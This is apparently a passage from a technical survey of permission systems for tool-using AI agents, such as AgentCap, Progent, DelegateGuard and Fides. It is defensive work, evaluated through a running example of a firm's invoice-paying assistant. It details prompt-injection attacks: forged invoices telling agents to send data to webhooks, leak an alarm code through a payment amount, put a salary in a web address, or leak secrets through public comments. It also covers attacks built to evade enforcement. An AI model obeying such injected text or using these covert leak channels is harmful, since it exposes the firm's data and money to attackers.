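With the checks in place and no attacks, agents completed three fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, a negligible delay.

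Three kinds of attack still succeeded against GPT-4o. Some only tried to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the attacker's value arrived through a field that whoever wrote the policy had forgotten to mark as untrusted.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 must partly reflect the model's own resistance to the attacks, because it ran under the same policies, with the same gaps, and AgentCap can't block attacks that only ask for text. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, with attack texts fixed in advance, and leave adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defense, to future work. An attacker who knew the policy would look for the unprotected arguments and unmarked fields that let attacks through with GPT-4o. The results are good evidence that the checks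 stop ordinary injected calls, but they don't show how AgentCap would perform against someone trying to get around it.

### Who writes the limits

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks, and froze them before the tests. Policies written this way are easy to get wrong. With their own analysis program, they found that one customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer, because the rule on earlier steps conflicted with a rule on forbidden combinations.

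*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the limits. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model turns the user's request into rules on tools and arguments. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes, and a program called a solver checks whether each new policy is an attenuation of the old one. If it is, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model can restrict messages to that name without approval. If a poisoned email leads the model to propose allowing the inbox to be forwarded, the solver detects the expansion and the change needs approval.

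With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though the test setup approved every policy expansion. Only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of adaptive attack, which raised the success rate only slightly.

Other researchers found larger losses of completed tasks and some loose limits. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison, also with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.64 percent of tasks under attack, against AgentCap's 74.88 percent. Its generated rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had left out. Sharma and colleagues used the newer Sonnet 5 to write the policies and found no loss of completed tasks. But in the rent example, Progent would also have let the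 agent set the rent to 0 or 0.01. Its leakage was 10.3 percent, between the figures for the two lists based on the benchmark's solutions. When they repeated the test with identical input, 5 to 8 percent of Progent's decisions changed because the model had written different policies.

**MiniScope.** Online services already group their operations into OAuth scopes, such as "read email". *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes which scopes an agent's plan requires and asks the user to approve them. It chooses scopes that cover every planned operation with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight depends on how many operations it permits. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether this choice is unique. Counting operations also ignores how harmful each one is, although developers can weight scopes differently.

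Leading models from 2025 given the same job found the smallest set of scopes in only 70 to 83 percent of cases. People also grant too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough. MiniScope can't help once the user has approved a scope, because it doesn't restrict arguments. Zhu and colleagues report no attack success rates. In their simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on the user's habits. People who see that many questions may stop reading them.

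**IntentCap**, described in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), also has a model write the limits, as short-lived permissions called leases. A deterministic checker accepts a lease only if every field comes from the right kind of source: the user's request, workflow instructions, the tool's definition, or data observed while the agent works. If the user asks the agent to report a problem in one software repository, the lease must copy the repository's name from the request, and a different name in a PDF can't replace it.

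The checker accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 events replayed from four benchmarks. When Zheng and colleagues treated all four sources as equally trusted, it accepted 94 percent of the actions it should have refused, so the protection depends heavily on the distinction between sources. They haven't yet measured attack success with a live agent or tested adaptive attacks.

| System | Who writes the limits | What it checks in a call | Main result |
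|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | A person | Tool, purpose, source of protected arguments | Attack success down from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o |
| Progent | A model; expansions need approval | Tool and arguments | Attack success down from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o |
| MiniScope | A program, from existing scopes; the user approves | Whether an approved scope covers the operation | Six connectors with excessive permissions found |
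| IntentCap | A model, within the user's request | Source of each field | No unsafe action accepted in 3,746 replayed events |

Mellafe Zuvic bans models from writing limits, even when a policy is being prepared, which rules out both Progent and IntentCap. This is stricter than necessary, because a model that sees only the user's request isn't exposed to injected text, and a model that can only narrow existing limits can't give an attacker any new access. The ban is justified for Progent's expansions, where a model that has read untrusted data proposes wider access and a tired user may approve it.

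Honest mistakes are harder to exclude. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that limits derived from ordinary language can be ambiguous. If the firm's owner asks the assistant to "pay the usual bills", a model setting the limits might allow payments to a supplier the firm stopped using last year. It might also make the limits too narrow. In two of the failed repairs reported by Bouras and colleagues, the model that predicted the necessary permissions had left out the right to change the faulty file.

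The firm can combine the two approaches. The bookkeeper sets the outer limits by hand, allowing payments only to three suppliers and capping each payment at €500, and changes them only when a supplier changes. For each task, a model can propose narrower limits, such as paying only the courier today, and a program checks that the proposal is within the bookkeeper's limits. If the model makes the limits too narrow, a bill goes unpaid until somebody notices. If it leaves them too wide, the assistant can still pay only the three suppliers, up to €500 at a time.

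## Passing narrowed authority to sub-agents

The sub-agent that extracts figures from the firm's invoices needs far less authority than the assistant. It also reads every invoice in full, so a forged invoice is likely to fool it first. The firm's software should derive a narrower grant for the sub-agent and never hand it the assistant's own token.

### From the owner to the sub-agent

In *DelegateGuard*, the design for agents that delegate to one another, a grant has seven fields:

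$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle.$$

The firm's two grants could look like this:

| Field | Assistant | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| $h$, holder | Assistant | Sub-agent |
| $p$, purpose | `invoices` | `invoices/extract` |
| $L$, labels of the data it may handle | Invoices, payment details | Invoices |
| $O$, operations | Read, pay, transmit, delegate | Read, transmit |
| $S$, sinks | Three suppliers' accounts, bookkeeper's mailbox, internal messages | Internal messages |
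| $d$, remaining depth of delegation | 1 | 0 |
| $r$, revoked | No | No |

The software that fetches the data attaches the labels, so the model doesn't choose them. No field covers amounts, so a separate check has to enforce the €500 limit.

A child grant $G_c$ is valid under its parent $G_p$ only if

$$p_c \preceq p_p,\quad L_c \subseteq L_p,\quad O_c \subseteq O_p,\quad S_c \subseteq S_p,\quad d_c < d_p.$$

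The first condition means that the child's purpose is either the same as the parent's or starts with it, followed by a slash. The November job then runs like this:

1. The firm's owner asks the assistant to settle the month's invoices. A program outside the model, the trusted adapter, issues the root grant from a template for that kind of job.
2. The assistant requests a sub-agent. The enforcement point compares the two grants and creates the child only if it meets all five conditions.
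3. The sub-agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction to send the contents to an outside webhook, and its model tries to obey. The enforcement point refuses, because the webhook isn't among the sub-agent's sinks.
4. The sub-agent sends its figures to the assistant. The enforcement point treats this message as a transmission too, and checks its labels and sink.
5. The assistant pays the bills under its own grant.

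For every request, the enforcement point checks the holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink against the grant. It also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it.

Revocation cascades from a grant to any grants derived from it. If the owner cancels the job halfway through, the firm's software revokes the assistant's grant, which also revokes the sub-agent's. This matters because many agent frameworks queue tasks, and a sub-agent may start work after someone has canceled its job. Redell's family tree of capabilities had the same property in 1974.

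### Depth limits

In DelegateGuard, each child agent must have a smaller depth number than its parent, and an agent with depth 0 can't delegate. The two IETF proposals for signed tokens instead count depth up from 0 at the root to a maximum called `del_max_depth`.

The two proposals' maximums count different things, however. Suppose the firm wants to allow exactly one delegation, from the assistant to the sub-agent. In the March version of Niyikiza's draft, it would set the maximum to 1, the depth of the sub-agent's token. In Agent Delegation Chain, proposed in Asor's *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026), the maximum is the number of tokens in the chain, so the firm would set it to 2. Using 1 there would block the sub-agent, while using 2 in Niyikiza's draft would let the sub-agent create sub-agents of its own.

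Asor's verification steps also compare the chain's length only with the root token's maximum. If the root allows five tokens and the assistant writes a maximum of two into the sub-agent's token, the sub-agent can still delegate. The rules only prevent the sub-agent from writing a maximum above two into its children's tokens.

A depth limit adds less security than it seems to, because every child is already at least as narrow as its parent, so a long chain can't permit anything that a short one couldn't. In the DelegateGuard experiments, giving agents more depth than they needed allowed no additional attack to succeed. Short chains are quicker to verify and easier for a person to follow, and Asor suggests a maximum of about five. But a depth limit doesn't restrict breadth. An assistant limited to one level of delegation can still create a thousand sub-agents, and Asor leaves that problem to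 whoever runs the system that issues the tokens.

### OAuth Token Exchange

With Token Exchange, a server and not the holder issues every new token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure. For the invoice job it would go as follows:

1. The assistant's software sends the server two tokens. One represents the firm, for which the assistant is acting, and the other identifies the sub-agent. The software also names the scope it wants and the service where the sub-agent will use the new token.
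2. The server checks both tokens and decides under its own policy whether to agree.
3. The server issues a new token for the sub-agent.

The main part of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "invoice-firm",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` entry names the agent now acting for the firm, and the inner one names the previous agent. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They also allow impersonation, in which the token names only the firm, so the folder service can't distinguish the sub-agent from the firm.

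Under the standard, the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one. The folder service has to trust the server because the new token contains no proof of what the old one allowed. A request can also cover more than the developer intended. For example, a sub-agent may need only to read the invoice folder and write to a spreadsheet. If the software requests "read" and "write" for both services in one token, the request covers every combination, including writing to the folder.

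A token exchange leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one. If the firm revokes the assistant's token, the sub-agent's token keeps working unless the server's developers have added cascading revocation.

The record of earlier agents is weak as well. Asor notes that a service should consider only the current actor when deciding on access, and treat the nested entries as history. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unsigned note sent to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in 2026, argues that a dishonest agent could combine tokens from two jobs to make the history show a delegation that never happened. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and checking this history.

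| | The holder narrows its token | A server issues each token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | Works offline | Needs the server |
| Ensuring that the child is narrower | The enforcement point checks the whole chain | The server applies its policy |
| Revoking a parent | Stops its children once the enforcement point has the news | Stops its children only if the server supports this |
| Limiting the number of children | Not possible in the token | The server can refuse |

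Niyikiza considers it impractical for agents to contact the server at each step if they call tools in quick succession or work across several companies. The extra trip would hardly matter for the invoice firm, which has one sub-agent whose model takes seconds to read an invoice. A server that handles every delegation can also count them, refuse the hundredth, and cut off a whole chain at once.

Revocation can also cascade through offline tokens, but with a delay. In Asor's design, the enforcement point checks every token in the chain against a published revocation list and refuses the request if any of them is listed. Its copy of the list may be out of date, so Asor recommends that the tokens agents use to call tools last only seconds or minutes. Asor sees the two approaches as complementary, and a firm could send the first, widest delegation through a server and let agents derive the rest.

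### Delegation Capability Tokens

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest extending the protocols agents already use with tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow. They start with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and point out that it gives a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to allow only reading, for example. An agent that passes its open connection or access key to a sub-agent therefore gives the sub-agent full use of the tool as well.

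A proposed Delegation Capability Token, based on macaroons or Biscuit, would wrap the access key in caveats. In the proposal's example, a sub-agent can use a Google Drive server only to read one project folder. Each agent further down the chain could add its own restrictions.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this brief proposal as an illustration, not a definitive design, and specify no token format. They suggest that the token becomes invalid if the sub-agent tries to exceed its limits, whereas with macaroons and Biscuit the service only refuses the request. A single injected instruction that prompts such an attempt could then stop the firm's invoice processing, as with AgentCap's trust score.

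The same danger applies to their "circuit breakers", which would cancel tokens along the whole chain if an agent's reputation dropped or its behavior looked suspicious. That may be worth the risk to protect a hospital's records, but a firm that has to pay its courier by Friday may prefer to refuse only the bad request and alert someone.

An agent may be able to do a task without being able to judge which other agents are fit to do it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others, and an outside verifier that approves doubtful grants. For long delegation chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Since a model has no money to pay damages, accepting liability makes sense only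 if a company backs the agent financially.

### Binding a token to its holder

Proof of possession binds a token to one holder's key. Some systems also forbid the holder to delegate. SPKI, an older certificate standard, includes a do-not-delegate flag in its permissions, and a depth limit stops the last agent in a chain from delegating.

Karp, in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that such bans make systems less secure. Karp's example is a database, but the argument applies directly to the firm. Suppose the assistant's token allows reading and paying and has reached its maximum depth. The sub-agent needs only to read, but the firm's developer can't derive a read-only token for it. The work still has to get done, and the developer has two easy ways to do it:

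- **Sharing the credential.** The developer gives the sub-agent the assistant's token and key, and the sub-agent can now pay suppliers.
- **Proxying.** The developer writes a short program that takes the sub-agent's requests and sends them on as the assistant's.

In both cases the ban only hides the sub-agent from the bank's records. Proxies are also easy to build. In *Access control use cases* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among capability programmers, one participant said that software can generate a proxy automatically if the service has a machine-readable description of its interface. Tools for language models usually come with such a description.

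The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* describes users who paste their own OAuth token into an agent's prompt because the system offers no second step of delegation. The service can't tell the agent's requests from the user's, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without also revoking the user's.

*Capability Myths Demolished* explains what can stop delegation, though it doesn't make the proxy argument for which it is sometimes cited. Miller and colleagues show that in a system of object references, Alice can pass Bob a capability only if she already has a reference to Bob. Someone who doesn't want Bob to get it therefore has to make sure that no path leads from Alice to Bob. Removing the path also stops Alice from acting as Bob's proxy, since a proxy has to exchange messages with the person it serves. For the firm, this means running the sub-agent without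 a network connection and letting it send messages only to the assistant, neither of which a flag in a token does.

The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, edited by Karp, concludes that all restrictions on delegation are "discretionary" because only the most restrictive environments can prevent sharing and proxying.

Binding a token to a key prevents a thief who has only the token from using it. It doesn't stop the holder from acting as a proxy for someone else, but a proxy works only while the holder cooperates. Binding also makes responsibility traceable, because the bank can see whose key signed a payment. If the assistant signed it on behalf of somebody else, the firm still has to answer for it.

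Some capability theorists accept this second point, and Karp is one of them. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, set out to answer the criticism that capability systems can't record whom to blame. Their protocol, Horton, puts a pair of small forwarding objects on each connection between two parties. Suppose Alice uses a service of Carol's and wants to share it with Bob:

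1. Alice's forwarder asks Carol's to create access for Bob.
2. Carol creates a new forwarder labeled with Bob's identity.
3. Carol wraps it so that only Bob can unwrap it, and Alice passes the package on. Alice can't open it, so she can't use it to make requests that Carol would blame on Bob.
4. Bob unwraps it in a way that also confirms that it came from Carol, and not from Alice pretending to be Carol.

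When Alice delegates to Bob through Horton, Carol can log Bob's requests separately and shut him off without affecting Alice. Alice doesn't have to use Horton. She could give Bob her own access directly, but Carol would then blame her for whatever Bob did. That gives Alice a reason to delegate openly instead of hiding it, as she would have reason to do under a ban.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because binding a token to a key doesn't require a ban on delegation. In Niyikiza's design, the assistant can derive a child token bound to the sub-agent's key, which protects both tokens from theft and lets the firm revoke the child separately. Karp's objection is convincing, but it applies to flat bans and tight depth limits. If the firm's developer later adds a step to the job, the firm should raise the depth limit before the developer finds a way around it.

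Some restrictions on holders can do little. In the March version of Niyikiza's draft, some tokens let an agent delegate the use of tools but not call them. If such an agent derives a token that can call tools, it must bind that token to a different key. This protects the firm if someone steals one key. But the rule doesn't require the second key to belong to another agent, so a planning agent that can create keys could delegate to itself.

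Karp would replace bans with requests, such as "please do not delegate", and ask anyone who ignores them to record a reason. That may work with office staff, but Bucci and colleagues concede that agents are likely to ignore such restrictions and that threats of punishment are unlikely to help. They also think responsibility lies with whoever gave the agent its task or supplied the model, never with the agent itself, especially one that exists for only a few seconds. A signature from the sub-agent is still useful to the firm because it shows which job produced a bad figure and which grant to revoke.

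Bucci and colleagues doubt that a model can avoid revealing a key to someone who asks for it cleverly enough. Their draft includes Karp's proposal for a policy enforcer, an ordinary program that holds all the secrets and uses them for the agent only when its rules allow.

### When the sub-agent persuades the assistant

A holder can also unknowingly act as a proxy, as the assistant does when it pays whatever the sub-agent reports. The sub-agent might also say that the bookkeeper has approved a €480 bill from the courier. If the assistant believes the message, it pays with its own token, and every signature is valid.

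In the worst case, the assistant does whatever the sub-agent suggests. Write $P$ for what each may do directly. The sub-agent's authority is then

$$P(\text{sub-agent}) \cup P(\text{assistant}).$$

Narrowing the sub-agent's grant shrinks only the first set. Asor correctly says that prompt injection can't make a sub-agent exercise authority its parent lacked, but that doesn't help here, because the parent has the authority and uses it.

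The usual capability remedy for confused deputies is to require whoever names a resource to supply the capability for it. That doesn't work here either, because the sub-agent would need a capability to pay the courier before it could report a courier bill, and the firm created the sub-agent so that the model reading the invoices couldn't make payments.

The firm can do better by restricting what the sub-agent can report. Ordinary code can require the report to consist of an invoice number, one of three supplier names and an amount, and discard everything else. The claim about the bookkeeper's approval then never reaches the assistant's model. A false amount can still reach it, so the code should also compare the amount with the firm's own order records, which the invoice's sender can't change.

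The firm can also narrow the assistant's authority before the report arrives. If today's job is to pay the courier, whose bills are about €40, the software can give the assistant a token for one payment of up to €60 to the courier. A persuasive sub-agent can then cost the firm at most €60 instead of €500.

Tomašev and colleagues look for a remedy in the models, and want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, each of which passes on any request that looks acceptable, a small misunderstanding or a planted instruction can pass through many agents. It would help if an assistant asked why a €40 bill had become €480, but the firm can't rely on that, because the invoice that fooled one model may fool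 the next.

### DelegateGuard's experiments

*DelegateGuard* reports tests on five kinds of office work: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. Each attack planted instructions in one of three places: the output of tools, memory that agents shared, or messages between agents. The instructions told the agent to send data to an outside sink, create a child with wider authority, or act after its grant had been revoked. This makes $5 \times 3 \times 3 = 45$ attacks, each paired with a legitimate transmission.

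DelegateGuard blocked all 45 scripted attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate transmissions. For each of 517,401 Enron emails, it also correctly allowed a reply to the user and blocked a copy to a webhook. As the paper acknowledges, these results show only that the code follows its specification. Every attack involved a request for something the grant didn't include, and the check doesn't use the text of an email, so testing it on more emails only repeats the same comparison.

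The researchers then let two small open models read the planted instructions and propose actions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals, again as its rules require. The main finding is how often the models made them, which matters because a firm may well choose a small, cheap model for a dull job like extracting figures. Leading models resist far more often, so little can be inferred about them from these numbers.

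In a further 90 runs, half of them with attacks, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B held longer, free-form conversations and could revise a plan after a refusal. They proposed 102 unsafe actions. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of the 45 with it. The agents completed all the legitimate tasks with DelegateGuard in place. After a refusal in one email job, the model proposed the same transmission to the same webhook, and the enforcement point refused again.

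All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's permitted sink is a comment that outsiders can read, and every attacked code-review run leaked. The rate of 0.20 therefore reflects the makeup of the benchmark, in which one job in five has a public sink. The rate of such leaks might be zero at a firm whose agents never write anywhere public, and would be much higher at one whose agents mostly post public comments. The paper proves that no check could have prevented the nine leaks without examining the content of the messages.

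The researchers also wrote 26 attacks meant to get around the rules, most of which stayed within the permissions the agent already had. In one type, the agent left the label off secret data. In another, one agent wrote a secret to shared memory for a second agent to send out.

| Defense | Leaks from 26 attacks | Legitimate transmissions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of allowed sinks | 3 | 0 |
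| Rules on where labeled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing messages for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better here than a fixed list of sinks, which takes minutes to write. The same three attacks got past both, again through public code-review comments.

DelegateGuard outperformed the plain list of permitted sinks in ten further tests. In five, the sub-agent tried to finish a job after somebody had canceled it. In the other five, it tried to send a kind of data it had no right to handle to a sink on the list. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, while the list allowed them because it records neither cancellations nor types of data. These tests also confirm the specification more than they measure resistance to attackers, but both failures are plausible in a real office. The firm could prevent the first with a caretaker in front of each sink.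 Preventing the second requires labels that the agent can't remove. In the 26 attacks, the researchers assumed that agents declared their own labels.

The most useful experiment for the firm changed the root grant but not the enforcement point. With a minimal grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added a single outside webhook to the grant, as a developer might for convenience, 30 succeeded. The enforcement point still refused the other 15, which were attempts to act after revocation. The attackers' instructions named that webhook, whereas a real attacker would first have to find an outside destination that the firm had allowed and that the attacker could read from. Still, one careless entry defeated the system's protections against outside transmissions and sub-agents with wider authority, although the enforcement point worked correctly throughout.

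Other mistakes did less harm. Extra labels or an unused operation changed nothing. A wrong label or a missing transmit operation blocked all 45 legitimate transmissions, which somebody would notice within the hour. An extra sink would go unnoticed until an attacker used it, so the firm should have a person confirm every new outside sink before it enters a root grant.

Each check took one or two microseconds. Making sure that agents cannot bypass the checks takes more work. Every tool call, message, memory write and new sub-agent has to pass through the enforcement point, and the network must block any direct connection an agent tries to open.

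## Harm within the limits: what a rule about requests cannot decide

The nine leaks in DelegateGuard's code-review job got past an enforcement point that worked correctly. The agent had permission to post review comments, outsiders could read them, and the enforcement point did not check their contents. *DelegateGuard* gives a short proof (Proposition 1) that any check of this kind leaves the same gap.

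### The proof

The proposition covers checks that consider only the holder $h$, the purpose $p$, the operation $o$, the data labels $L$, the sink $s$ and whether every grant in the chain is still active. Such a check $D$ ignores the content and length of the message, so for any two messages $m$ and $m'$,

$$D(h, p, o, L, s, m) = D(h, p, o, L, s, m').$$

Now suppose that an agent has permission to write to a sink that an outsider can read:

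1. The check allows some harmless message to that sink. Otherwise the permission would be useless.
2. The agent replaces the harmless text with a secret and changes nothing else.
3. The check gives the same answer as before, so the secret goes out.
4. The outsider reads it.

The proposition is slightly too strong in covering "arbitrary secret content", because step 2 holds only if the labels stay the same. If trusted software attaches the labels and the grant doesn't cover payroll data, the check can refuse a message containing a salary because of its label. The substitution works if the agent can leave labels off, or if its job requires the secret's label anyway. The code-review agent, for example, has to handle details of an unpublished security flaw to comment on the code.

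### What it costs to close the gap

The most obvious remedy is a caveat that checks the message's content. *DelegateGuard* tested an extreme version, a monitor that blocked every message containing a marker planted in the secret. The monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks were supposed to send the marked data to the user or to an internal system. The fifth must have been code review. On these tests, scanning only the public comments would therefore have stopped the leaks without blocking any legitimate task. *DelegateGuard* recommends combining capabilities with content checks on public sinks, but leaves building the combination to future work.

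A real scan would do worse than this one, which was given the exact string to look for. A model can paraphrase a secret, translate it or spell it backwards. A second model could check what the text means, but the text might mislead that model too.

Limiting volume works better for large secrets than for small ones. If each message can take one of $k$ forms, then the contents of $n$ messages can convey at most

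$$n \log_2 k \text{ bits}.$$

A limit of 200 characters per email would stop the assistant from sending the whole invoice folder at once, but not from sending a password. Even the data diode, which passes only integers, can carry a password a piece at a time. A limit on the total across many messages is a quota, so it also needs a shared count.

Payments can also leak secrets, since each supplier sees the amounts it receives. Suppose the cleaner's invoice mentions that the office alarm code is 7319. A hidden instruction in the courier's invoice could make the assistant pay the courier €73.19, revealing the code in a way that a scan of outgoing messages wouldn't catch. With amounts of up to €500 in whole cents, a single payment can convey about 15.6 bits, more than enough for a four-digit code.

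The firm could instead ask somebody to approve each release, a decision security researchers call declassification. A third-party caveat can require a discharge from a person or program that has read the message. The discharge should include a hash of the exact text, so the assistant can't change the text afterward. The June version of Niyikiza's signed-token draft, *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), leaves approvals out of its basic check. An extension would have to define what the approver signs, how long the approval stays valid, and how a child token preserves the requirement.

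Reviewing permission requests takes attention. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve about 93 percent of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The declining attention is more worrying than the high approval rate, because an attacker needs just one careless approval. The high rate might only mean that most requests are harmless.

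Finally, the firm could remove every sink that outsiders can read. DelegateGuard reports that 36 of 84 attacks leaked when three more jobs with public sinks were added, and that none leaked when all the permitted sinks were treated as internal. The firm might let its assistant write only to a drafts folder and have a person send the mail, but that person would then be an approver, with all the same problems.

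A sink is also easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues count every web request as one, even a request that only fetches a page, because the address can contain data that the server records. They mention a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access still posted on a public wiki and exchanged messages with other agents.

### A forged invoice for a permitted sum

Some harm doesn't involve a secret. The courier usually bills about €40. In November, an invoice arrives for €480 for deliveries that never took place, and the assistant asks the bank to pay it. The courier is an approved supplier, the amount is under €500, and the month's total is still under €1,000, so every caveat holds and the bank pays.

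A genuine bill for €480 would have produced the same request. The genuine and forged bills differ in whether a van came to the office, which the bank can't learn from a payee and an amount. Lowering the limit to €60 would stop this invoice but not a forged one for €45.

The limit on payees still determines who can profit. If an outsider forged the invoice, the money goes to the courier's real account, and the firm can ask for it back. But a dishonest courier, or someone who has taken over the courier's account, can keep the money.

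To catch the forgery, the firm has to check the invoice against its own order and delivery records. It can enforce this with a third-party caveat that requires a discharge from a program that holds the records. For this to work, somebody has to record every delivery, and the assistant must not be able to edit the records.

### A permitted email with confidential text

Suppose the firm also lets its assistant email the three suppliers to query their bills. The courier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the courier copies of the stationer's invoices, which show the firm's discount. The assistant pastes them into an email to the courier. A check on recipients allows the email because the courier's address is on the list.

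This is the substitution in Proposition 1, with the courier as the outsider. The firm can't remove the sink without stopping the assistant from querying bills. A scan for prices would also block legitimate questions about the courier's own prices. The firm wants a rule that lets each supplier see only its own invoices. To apply that rule, the enforcement point has to know which invoices the text came from.

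### Two permissions that are harmless apart

In the third case, the assistant can already fetch web pages to look up suppliers' opening hours, and the owner, who wants help with wages, also lets it read the payroll folder. Neither permission alone would let it leak salaries, because a leak requires both reading the figures and sending them to an outsider. With both, it can follow an injected instruction to fetch a page from `evil.example` with a salary in the address, which sends the salary to that site.

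Each permission could have been a proper attenuation of the owner's authority. The subset rule compares a child grant only with its parent, so it doesn't account for what the holder can do by combining that grant with another.

A simple defense is to forbid an agent to hold both. In AgentCap's policy language, the firm would assign each capability to a group and write:

```
deny_combination payroll_and_web {
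  payroll_data + outside_web
}
```

The policy engine then refuses to issue a web token in a session that already holds a payroll token, or the other way around. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran their analysis program on a customer-service policy with eight capabilities. It classified all 28 pairs and found six that the policy forbade. None of the remaining pairs combined sensitive data with a way to contact outsiders. An analysis like this is reliable only if the grouping is correct, and a policy author could easily forget that fetching a page sends data.

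Rules about combinations of permissions also block some harmless actions. This one would stop the assistant from adding up the wages and then checking when the courier opens, even though no salary figures would leave the firm. If three permissions are dangerous only when an agent has all of them, AgentCap's compiler still bans every pair.

The rule can also miss the harmful case. The assistant could save the salaries in a summary file on Monday and read the file on Tuesday, in a new session that never holds the payroll token. Or a sub-agent could read the payroll and report the figures to an assistant that holds only the web token. To catch either leak, the rule would have to track the salaries themselves from the folder to the web request.

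### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and passing them on to everything that a program computes from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system for agents at Microsoft, called Fides. One label records who may read a value, and another records whether it came from a trusted source. A value computed from $x$ and $y$ is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

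$$\text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y).$$

The stationer's invoices might have the readers {owner, bookkeeper, stationer}, and the courier's invoices might have the readers {owner, bookkeeper, courier}. An email that draws on both can go only to the owner or the bookkeeper. The enforcement point therefore refuses to send it to the courier, but allows an email asking the courier about the courier's own bill.

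For the payroll, the firm could use a policy that allows a web request if the site is a permitted reader of the data *or* if nothing untrusted influenced the request. Costa and colleagues relate the second part to an older idea, robust declassification. The owner can still decide to send salaries to a new payroll company, but a stranger's text can't cause it. The attack then goes like this:

1. The assistant reads the forged invoice, which has the label "untrusted".
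2. It reads the payroll, whose only permitted reader is the owner.
3. The injected instruction leads it to request a page with a salary in the address. The address inherits both labels.
4. The enforcement point refuses, because `evil.example` is not a permitted reader and the request depends on untrusted text.

A caveat that depends only on a single request can't make this distinction. The number 52300 in a web address could be a salary or a product code that the owner typed. Two runs with different histories can produce identical requests, which will either both pass the caveat or both fail it. The labels differ because they summarize where the data came from. A token could include a caveat about labels, but only if trusted software tracked them and supplied them with each request.

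The drawback is that labels spread. Once the model has read the payroll, Fides has to treat everything the model writes afterward as possibly containing a salary. To slow this down, Fides puts restricted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model, which has no tools, extract something from it. If the second model can answer only yes or no, the answer reveals at most one bit, and a policy can allow that risk. The version that Costa and colleagues tested didn't restrict answers in this way.

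In a test of Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against Fides with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. The attacks were fixed in advance, but the checks don't depend on the model resisting them.

On banking tasks, which resemble the firm's work, the ordinary agent completed 98.8 percent and Fides with its checks on completed 52.5 percent. Many of the failures were intended, because those tasks asked the agent to read a bill and pay it, and reading the bill made the agent's context untrusted. Like PACT's provenance check, Fides can't distinguish the courier's genuine €40 bill from the forged €480 one, because both amounts come from outside the firm.

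Fides also allows small leaks through the agent's choices. An outsider who sees which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data that influenced them. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

### Labels on files

Several of the Fides researchers also worked on Flowsh, described by Kim and colleagues, which extends the approach to shell commands, whose effects nobody can reliably predict. Flowsh tracks which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and it checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall a request once it is sent.

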